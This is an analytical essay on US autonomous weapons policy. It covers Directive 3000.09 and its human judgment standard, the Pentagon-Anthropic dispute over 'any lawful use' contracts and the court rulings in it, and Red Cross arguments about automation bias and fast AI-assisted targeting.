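When the Pentagon released the current text, Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes the senior review as extra scrutiny on top of the usual bureaucracy. People on both sides have misread the policy. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks, a defense policy site, that advocacy groups seemed to imagine killer robots stockpiled in the Pentagon's basement, while many people inside the building thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons.

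The directive was a compromise from the start. It requires the military to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Human Rights Watch called the text inadequate in 2023, but it can defend the directive's central sentence now without contradicting itself, because a weak rule may still be better than none.

### Judgment without a person "in the loop"

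A weapon that fires without a person approving each attack can comply with the directive if commanders exercised enough judgment earlier, when they chose the weapon, the place and the time. People often describe the standard as a requirement to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack, but the directive does not contain that phrase.

Israel's Harpy drone has been able to search for enemy radar signals and destroy their source since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, as Tan points out. A commander might send such a drone for one hour over a stretch of desert where the only radars belong to the enemy. That commander has made a judgment about the target, the area and the duration, which may be enough. It probably would not be enough over a city with a civilian airport. Tan notes that American diplomats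 told the United Nations in 2016 that they had deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting.

Supporters of meaningful human control usually go further and want a person who understands the particular attack and can stop it. A drone that picks its own radar target in the desert might fail their standard even if every choice before launch was careful. Tan considers the phrase "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the Pentagon's, which is fair, and a treaty that used it would have to define it. Human Rights Watch at least quoted the standard that US policy contains.

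A Pentagon official made the opposite error, overstating the role the directive gives human operators. In a June statement to NOTUS, the official said that the department maintains in 3000.09 that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator. The official may have been describing what US forces do in practice, but that is hard to check. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

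Tan reads the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that it has fielded one. But the text requires only that an offensive autonomous weapon have the senior officials' approval or a waiver, and the Pentagon has not directly said that it has never deployed one.

### How the rule could weaken without a repeal

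The accusation has some support in the January memo, which orders that existing AI guidance be aligned and lets the Barrier Removal Board waive rules.

It isn't clear that the alignment order covers Directive 3000.09. The directive is about autonomy, which does not have to involve AI, and it belongs to the Pentagon's policy office, not the CDAO. But the directive requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan, which is plainly AI guidance. If the CDAO rewrote that plan, some of the requirements for weapons would change even if the directive itself did not. The sentence on human judgment would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the plan.

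The waiver power threatens the human judgment rule more directly. Read literally, it lets the board waive any part of the directive, including that rule. The directive's own waiver lets the deputy secretary excuse a weapon only from the senior review. The rules on design and testing still apply, so a drone rushed into service that way would still have to allow for human judgment. Hegseth put no such limit on the board. Still, waiving a rule for one program would leave it in place for the others, and there is no public sign that the board has waived any part of the directive.

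Human Rights Watch could have made a stronger argument from the cuts at the operational testing office, which, unlike the alleged repeal, demonstrably happened. Hegseth had removed most of the office's staff the year before. Under the directive, the office develops realistic testing standards for autonomous weapons, judges whether the systems it oversees have met them, and approves the test plans for major programs. A requirement becomes weaker when few people are left to check compliance, even if its wording never changes.

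### Trump's order, and a senator's questions

Three months after the Human Rights Watch article, Trump did put the directive up for revision in NSPM-11. He set a 90-day deadline, which fell on 3 September 2026, and ordered a review every year after that. The order is poor evidence that the January memo had already removed the rule. If anything, it suggests that the White House still regarded the directive as the policy in force.

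Trump asked Hegseth for an update that would ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, consistent with the rest of NSPM-11. He did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the human judgment standard. The closest policy to it in NSPM-11 is a requirement that AI be "controllable", which the White House text defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed.

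Controllability is a weaker standard than judgment. An operator who watches a drone hit the wrong truck and then recalls the drone has taken corrective action. The existing standard concerns judgment over the use of force itself, including the decision to attack. Replacing judgment with controllability would therefore loosen the rule, though nothing public shows that anyone has proposed doing so.

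Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) treated the 2023 directive as the policy in force and asked what would replace it. He worried that a quick revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise human judgment.

His argument, unlike the humanitarian one, is mostly about danger to American forces. A badly tested weapon could hit US troops, allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts them. The host government might then withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. An adversary who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied that possibility, and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked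 whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys such systems, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

These are good questions, but they are about what a revision might do. Gallego did not claim that the Pentagon had already weakened the rule. He wanted answers by 26 June. NOTUS reported that he had received no reply about a week after he wrote, but this means little because the deadline had not passed.

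### The Senate's attempt to put the standard into law

By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had taken up the same problem in its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would make the directive's review process law and require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

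According to the Arms Control Association, the senators tried to make the vague standard more specific. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give its controllers adequate data and record how it selected targets, including the logic it used. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use such records to reconstruct a mistaken attack without having to rely on what the operator and the manufacturer remembered.

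NOTUS complained that the bill still did not explain what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair because the senators specified what a machine must let a person do, but not how much that person must know or consider before using force. An operator could have a working stop button without knowing enough to decide when to press it.

The provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. This suggests that the standard still had support in Washington. But the defense bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and the text the Arms Control Association described in July was still a committee draft. Unless Congress enacts these provisions, the human judgment standard remains a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

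### New targeting doctrine, and a missing directive

In late June, Bloomberg reported from internal Pentagon documents that the military had revised its doctrine for choosing targets and expected AI to play a bigger part in future, according to the Russian news site Life.ru in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The Russian state news agency Sputnik gives a fuller summary in Chinese in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). It reports that people initiate actions under present rules, but the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals might require fully autonomous systems.

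Russian state media have an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, and the quotations are translated, so their exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. If the summary is roughly right, though, the doctrine is the clearest sign that military planners are thinking in the direction Human Rights Watch feared. It also indicates that in June, months after the supposed repeal, people were still meant to initiate attacks. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs attributed the revision to years of study, which would mean the work began well before Hegseth's memo.

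Doctrine of this kind guides the staffs who choose targets, while Directive 3000.09 governs the weapons, so changing one does not change the other. Trump's deadline for updating the directive passed in September, but as of early December 2026, neither a revised text nor any report that the Pentagon has issued one appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, as it has been with other AI work this year, or it may have finished the update and kept it private. It cleared the 2023 version for public release, so keeping this one private would be a departure.

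The department's recent announcements don't settle whether the rule was dropped. The milestones for the Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent reported on 2 December include career fields for robotics specialists and the choice of a commander, but none concerns the directive. Unless an unpublished update exists, the 2023 text still applies, including its sentence on human judgment.

### The case for new definitions

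A rewrite of the directive need not weaken it. Tan, writing for the legal site Just Security in July, argued that the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul. One problem is the term "specific target group". A semi-autonomous weapon may attack such a group once an operator has selected it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

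Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether drones that then hunt for the tanks one by one are still attacking the group a person selected or are selecting targets themselves. Tan adds that it might be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful one.

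The same drone can also belong to different categories depending on how the military uses it. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defense company, can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. The directive partly addresses this problem. It requires the senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless another exemption applies, and it bars commanders from modifying an exempt weapon for other uses without approval. But much still depends on how officials intend to use a weapon, which is harder for outsiders to verify than its capabilities.

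The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants a bigger change. Its *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. Such software can combine sensor data, assign targets to many drones and determine when to strike, and CSIS expects it to do so soon without a human operator in the loop. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or software directing the force.

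CSIS wants the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from combat in Ukraine. But its proposal would bring some targeting software under the directive's tests and reviews, which would close part of the gap that worries critics of decision-support systems.

It is uncertain how much of the gap the directive would close, because CSIS describes its scope in two ways. The formal definition covers software that selects and engages targets without a person. Elsewhere, CSIS writes that the directive would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Software that recommends a target for an officer to approve fits the broader description but not the formal definition. The United States already uses such software heavily, so the choice of wording would matter a great deal.

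CSIS also uses the word "autonomous" inconsistently. It says nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The Pentagon could also loosen the policy by changing its definitions. If it widened "specific target group" to include every tank in a chosen area, weapons that now need senior approval would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need it, even if the sentence about human judgment stayed the same. Anyone who reads a future version should therefore compare its glossary and exemptions with the 2023 text before looking for that sentence.

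Human Rights Watch was wrong in March. The January memo had not removed the human judgment requirement, and the word "apparently" does little to excuse a claim that anyone could have checked. Its underlying worry has held up better. The president has since ordered a rewrite of the directive on a short deadline and, if the summaries of Bloomberg's report are accurate, military planners have begun to describe a future in which AI initiates attacks. Neither development repeals the requirement, and a Republican-led committee has voted to make it harder to remove. The accusation would become true in substance if the Pentagon deleted the requirement from the new directive, or exempted so many weapons from senior review that nobody checked whether they met it.

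## The charge that "any lawful use" contracts remove a needed limit

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on its own, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change the limits in a contract. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract ruled out such limits, which critics think the military still needs.

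### How the dispute began

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of their falling-out with Anthropic is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For most of the relationship, the two bans caused no trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

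That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. Amodei thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

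Lin's chronology puts the Pentagon's demand months before the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. By that timeline, the raid may have hardened the dispute but can't have started it. Some accounts date the demand later, including the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which says the Pentagon reportedly made it after Anthropic asked about Claude's role in the raid.

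Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

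Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late the same day, Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* for the Arms Control Association. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March.

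### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to two courts to challenge Hegseth's designation, which relied on two laws. Lin considered a 2010 provision that defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism. On the morning of 4 March, a day after the date on the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin found that hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

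The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that a redesigned Claude might not perform functions it considered necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor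 that openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

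For now the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems, and it has mostly done so. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that it reaffirmed the blacklist in early September, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A week later its technology chief confirmed that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had been moved off Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The break was never complete across the government. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring.

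### Does rejecting a ban show a plan to build the weapon?

The simplest argument against the Pentagon runs as follows:

1. The Pentagon rejected a supplier's ban on fully autonomous weapons.
2. Nobody rejects such a ban without wanting to do what it forbids.
3. The Pentagon therefore plans to use such weapons.

Critics imply this argument more often than they state it. Human Rights Watch came close to stating it in March, four days after the blacklisting, in an article whose title described a "dangerous slide toward fully autonomous killing." Liang's report for the Arms Control Association gives both sides' statements and the dates but doesn't make the argument, so anyone who attributes the inference to the association is adding it themselves.

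Documents and conduct both support the claim that the Pentagon rejected the ban. In an April order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare as the "impetus" for the designation.

The claim that anyone who rejects a ban must want the banned use is much weaker. A tenant who plans to have no overnight guests can still refuse a lease that requires the landlord's approval for them. The Pentagon's stated objection is also about who has control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

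As an example of what worried him, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations, and Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Still, an officer under attack would not want to phone a supplier to ask whether its terms cover the weapon that could stop the attack. So even someone who never intends to send out drones that choose their own targets has a reason to reject the ban.

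The Pentagon's demand is also poor evidence of a plan for any particular weapon, because it is so broad. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction, and Hegseth's order covers all AI contracts, including those for office software.

A critic could answer that the Pentagon would not have gone to so much trouble for an option it never expected to use. Claude was the only AI model on some of its classified networks, and replacing it took months. The strength of this argument depends partly on which court is right about the Pentagon's motive. If Hegseth was punishing public criticism, as Lin found, the severity of the punishment is little evidence of the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit instead found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it "deemed essential". That finding supports the critics a little, but the term covered any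 lawful use of Claude, and autonomous weapons were only part of that.

The premise is therefore an inference from conduct, and it does not hold as a general rule. The evidence better supports a narrower version, that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using AI this way. The Pentagon insisted on the option, and by Michael's own account the two sides had discussed exceptions.

Whether the Pentagon has plans depends on what kind of weapon the critics mean. It openly wants more autonomy in its weapons, and the Swarm Forge project and the Autonomous Warfare Command are evidence of this, independent of anything involving Anthropic. The claim that it plans to let a language model choose targets without a person has no comparable support. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model (the most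 advanced general-purpose AI) inside an autonomous weapon.

Congress has a better chance of finding out. A 2024 law requires the defense secretary to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's agreement complicates the argument further. Its national security chief said that the deal limits the company's models to the cloud (remote data centres) and rules out "edge" deployment on battlefield devices such as drones. She argued that this keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons because autonomous systems need a model at the edge. Hiebert reports her statement in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

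If her description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted one supplier's limit on weapons hours after blacklisting another supplier over its limit. That is hard to explain if the Pentagon wanted to put commercial models in autonomous weapons immediately. It fits better if the Pentagon objected to clauses that forbid using a model for a given purpose. Such clauses can lead to arguments in the middle of an operation, whereas a technical limit on where the model runs leaves less to argue about.

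But the cloud-only limit may also be weaker than it sounds. A model in a data centre could assign targets to drones over a radio or satellite link, without any OpenAI software on the drones themselves. CSIS expects drones to work this way. The limit would matter most where an enemy jams the link, because a drone would then need its own software to keep fighting.

Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He was a rival who had just lost the business, so readers should treat his opinion with as much caution as OpenAI's. Hiebert adds that the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days.

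### How strict is "lawful"?

A better argument, which holds whatever the Pentagon plans to do, is that a contract permitting every lawful use is only as strict as the law. If the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled, and the Pentagon decides for itself what the law allows, the contract adds almost no restriction.

Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues made this case in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, published on the international law blog Opinio Juris in the week of the deadline. The five academics asked who gets to interpret the law when technology moves quickly, and what happens when a government and a company read it differently. They also accused the Pentagon of exploiting a gap, arguing that the United States has opposed new rules specific to military AI while presenting existing law as a sufficient safeguard.

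The legal gap is real. Governments have argued for about a decade over whether autonomous weapons need binding rules of their own. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the dispute in April, Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, is a policy rather than a law.

An "any lawful use" contract still rules out some uses, because international humanitarian law applies to every weapon. An army could not lawfully send a drone that can't tell civilians from soldiers into a crowded town. But the law sets no error rate at which a weapon becomes illegal. If a model misidentifies one vehicle in fifty, Pentagon lawyers might consider that acceptable against an armoured column in open desert, while the company that trained the model might know that its errors rise sharply in dust or at night.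 Amodei made this kind of case for the weapons ban, telling Michael that the proposed limits came from how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

The same weakness is clearer in the surveillance ban. Officials might lawfully obtain location data, records of purchases and social media posts separately, and AI could then combine them into profiles of millions of people, even though each step was legal.

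The claim that the Pentagon would usually interpret "lawful" itself is also well supported, since its own lawyers review its weapons and operations. But this is normal for a military supplier, just as a company that makes missiles doesn't approve the targets. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations". Joel Thayer, a lawyer at AFPI, also agreed with Lin that an appeal to national security must not end judicial review.

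AFPI has a good answer on who should set the limits, but that answer leaves open what the limits should be. Hegseth could adopt Anthropic's two bans as Pentagon policy, or Congress could write them into law, without giving any company a veto.

The critics also suspect, based on speeches and reputation, that this Pentagon will read "lawful" loosely. Hiebert quotes Hegseth's September 2025 promise of "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and Dorsey and colleagues point to the administration's general approach to international law. Hegseth's slogan is a reason to look closely at the Pentagon's legal reviews, but neither article identifies a review that approved an unlawful use of AI.

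### How much the supplier's ban was worth

The charge holds only if the lost limit was also useful. Lin's court found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or directly observe how it used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The weapons ban was only a contractual promise. It gave the military's lawyers a reason to object to a forbidden use, and it gave Anthropic grounds to complain if the company heard about one.

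The government had the opposite fear, that Anthropic might build in undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality, Lawfare reported in July. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

Both bans were also narrow. Dorsey and colleagues call them "quite minimal", because they presumably allowed surveillance of foreigners and may have allowed targeting software that leaves the final decision to an officer. The military reportedly used Claude in this sort of supporting role during the Iran campaign, hours after the blacklisting. Restoring Anthropic's terms would therefore do little about automation bias or rushed approvals.

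A company can also drop its own limits. In 2025 Google abandoned its pledge against using AI for weapons and surveillance, and Anthropic loosened its broader safety policy on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. So someone can criticise "any lawful use" without wanting companies to write the rules of war. Dorsey and colleagues are uneasy about how much the military already depends on private technology, and they refuse to treat the dispute as a contest between patriotism and corporate virtue. They want contracts that say what is allowed, legal reviews suited to AI, and international standards for human control. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty, which would bind a government whichever supplier it used.

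Hiebert's article for CIGI focuses more on the effect on other suppliers. It quotes Luke Barnes, a research scientist at New York University, who warned that rewarding the first company willing to cross ethical lines "starts a race to the bottom". The timing of OpenAI's deal and xAI's willingness to supply its Grok model both fit that prediction. But Google had dropped its pledge a year earlier, and OpenAI says it kept its own limit, so these cases don't show that the blacklisting made any company lower its standards.

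The threat of punishment may matter more to suppliers than the reward. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson predicted in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts her reading, a supplier that openly refuses "any lawful use" could still lose its contract, but the Pentagon could no longer use the 2018 law to label it a security risk for refusing.

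## The Red Cross argument that faster targeting leaves too little human judgment

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries about officers rushing to approve targets that software recommends, a practice that Anthropic's two bans did not cover. The ICRC argues that a person can formally decide on every attack and still not exercise the judgment that the law of war requires.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, argues that a person has to decide whether each attack is lawful, because international humanitarian law binds people. That decision depends on the circumstances of the attack and takes time and information. Software that recommends targets quickly and in bulk leaves less time for each one. People also tend to trust machines, so the officer may approve whatever the software recommends. The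 ICRC concludes that armed forces must limit how they design and use such software.

### What the law asks of a person

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but says the humans who use them must comply with the law. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. The Pentagon would probably agree, since NSPM-11 also puts responsibility on commanders and agency heads.

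It is less clear which people make the important choices. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, argued in Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers have a responsibility for what their AI systems do. An engineer who sets the confidence level at which a model lists a truck as a target influences every later strike on a truck. The ICRC addresses its recommendations to developers as well as commanders, but it leaves the legal decision with the military.

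Suppose an army learns that a warehouse beside some flats held ammunition last week. Under the duty of distinction, an officer has to decide whether the warehouse is still a military target. The rule of proportionality then requires the officer to ask whether the expected harm to the neighbours would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions means considering whether a smaller bomb, a warning or a few hours' wait would reduce the harm. Software can estimate how many people are at home, but it can't settle how many deaths would be excessive, because the law has no formula for that and the value of the target depends on the rest of the campaign.

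The ICRC objects to letting a computer's estimate of civilian casualties replace a commander's decision, but not to the estimate itself. It notes that some armed forces already use such estimates, and that commanders treat them as one source of information.

### How approval becomes a formality

The ICRC uses "human rubber stamp" to mean someone who plans, decides on or launches an attack solely on the software's output, without considering other information reasonably available. Automation bias is one possible cause. The software can also make checking difficult. If it uses machine learning, the user may be unable to find out why it listed a building as a target. If one program feeds another, an early mistake can spread through the whole plan. Training data also lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to behave in ways the other doesn't expect.

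Faster targeting leaves less time to catch these problems. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Project ASGARD, a prototype British targeting system that soldiers tried in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes.

Volume has a similar effect. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, uses illustrative figures to compare a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with software that generates 50 in a day. One officer reviewing 50 targets in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each. Five officers would have an hour for each, so the time available depends on staffing as well as on the software. If an army buys the software partly to save staff, the time per target will be closer to 12 minutes.

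The law requires only "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a commander might say that war leaves no time for more checks. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that chooses a fast method of attack has created its own shortage of time and can't use it to excuse skipping precautions. This argument works well for planned strikes on buildings, which will usually still be there the next day, but less well for a mobile launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy has then set the deadline.

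### Do people really defer to targeting software?

The claim about automation bias is the easiest part of the argument to test, but it has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. The ICRC says the bias is particularly strong under pressure, and cites a report of an expert consultation it held with the Geneva Academy. Expert opinion is useful, but weaker evidence than an experiment on people who approve strikes.

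Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, ran such an experiment with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, also of Haifa. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, some with information from human intelligence officers and others with information from a decision-support system. People were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from humans, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

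The result fits what researchers call algorithmic aversion, a reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers mostly ignore this reluctance and assume without evidence that people defer to machines. That is a fair criticism of much of the debate, including the parts of the ICRC's case that treat such deference as established.

But the experiment answers only part of the ICRC's concern. As Shereshevsky describes it, the study measured whether people trusted software more than other people. The ICRC defines automation bias as relying on a machine even when other available information casts doubt on its output. To test for that bias, researchers would have to give participants a wrong recommendation along with evidence against it, and see how many noticed the error. Shereshevsky doesn't report how many people took part, whether any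 had military experience, or how large the difference in trust was. He calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations.

Trust may also grow with use. An officer who has seen a targeting system be right two hundred times may be less wary of it than someone using it for the first time in an experiment.

An officer can approve targets without real scrutiny even if they have no automation bias. Someone who distrusts the software but has 12 minutes and no second source of information can either approve the target or hold up the operation. So even a much larger study that found no bias would not refute the argument from speed and volume.

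When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap in approval between human and machine sources disappeared. Shereshevsky doesn't say whether approval rose for the software or fell for the humans. If it rose for the software, the extra detail may have reassured participants without helping them find mistakes. That matters for the ICRC's recommendation that software explain its outputs so that users can challenge them.

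Past errors show that the problem is older than today's AI. Georgia Tech (2026) lists several American cases. Vietnamese decoys often fooled Igloo White, a US sensor network in the Vietnam War. In 1988 a US Navy cruiser with the advanced Aegis combat system shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The list helps correct the idea that careful human judgment was the norm before AI. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, since the Belgrade bombing resulted from an intelligence mistake.

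Records from actual operations would be better evidence than any of this. The Pentagon could measure how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. A very high approval rate would not prove that officers were approving recommendations without scrutiny, because the software might be good, but it would be hard to defend if reviews took only a few seconds. It isn't clear that the Pentagon keeps such records. When pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

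### When every target is lawful

Shereshevsky worries more about an increase in lawful attacks, which careful review would not prevent. The law of war forbids some attacks, but it never obliges an army to hit every lawful target. Armies hold back for moral or practical reasons, often because they can't find or strike everything. Software that finds many more targets weakens that practical limit. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that this erodes what they call the principle of restraint. An army could then cause far more destruction than before without breaking any rule.

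The two lawyers suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support software. A strike might be presumed illegal if the expected civilian harm passed a fixed threshold, or an army might use the software only against high-value targets. But a defender who knew the threshold could move troops in among civilians to push every strike above it, and somebody would have to define "high-value".

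Shereshevsky acknowledges that this part of his work is theoretical. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software or would just work their staff harder. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, raised a similar worry in a statement to the UN Security Council, *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield*. She said new technology had brought "acceleration, amplification and escalation of destruction" instead of precision. She didn't name the wars she meant or try to separate the effect of AI from that of how the armies chose to fight.

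### The case that software can protect civilians

Defenders of these systems expect them to make attacks more careful. They often argue that AI could improve commanders' awareness of a situation and reduce their mental load, as CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* notes. An officer who no longer has to read hundreds of reports can focus more on the ones that matter.

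The ICRC accepts that careful use of AI could give commanders quicker and fuller information, improve compliance with the law and reduce the risk to civilians. Software could help an army choose the weapon likely to do the least incidental harm. It could also track where civilians are and warn troops about them, or recognise the emblems that mark hospitals and other protected sites. The ICRC already recommends that forces in cities consult open online sources to learn where civilians are, and it expects AI to help collect that information.

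The clearest example is in *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), a guest post on the ICRC's blog, which considers an attack on an electrical substation that supplies both a military site and a city. Without software, a commander might know only that some blackout was likely. A model of the power grid could estimate how long the blackout would last and which hospitals and water pumps would lose power. The law requires an attacker to consider foreseeable harm, so a commander who has that forecast can no longer treat the harm as too uncertain to weigh. Better prediction would make the duty more demanding in practice, though the legal rule stays the same.

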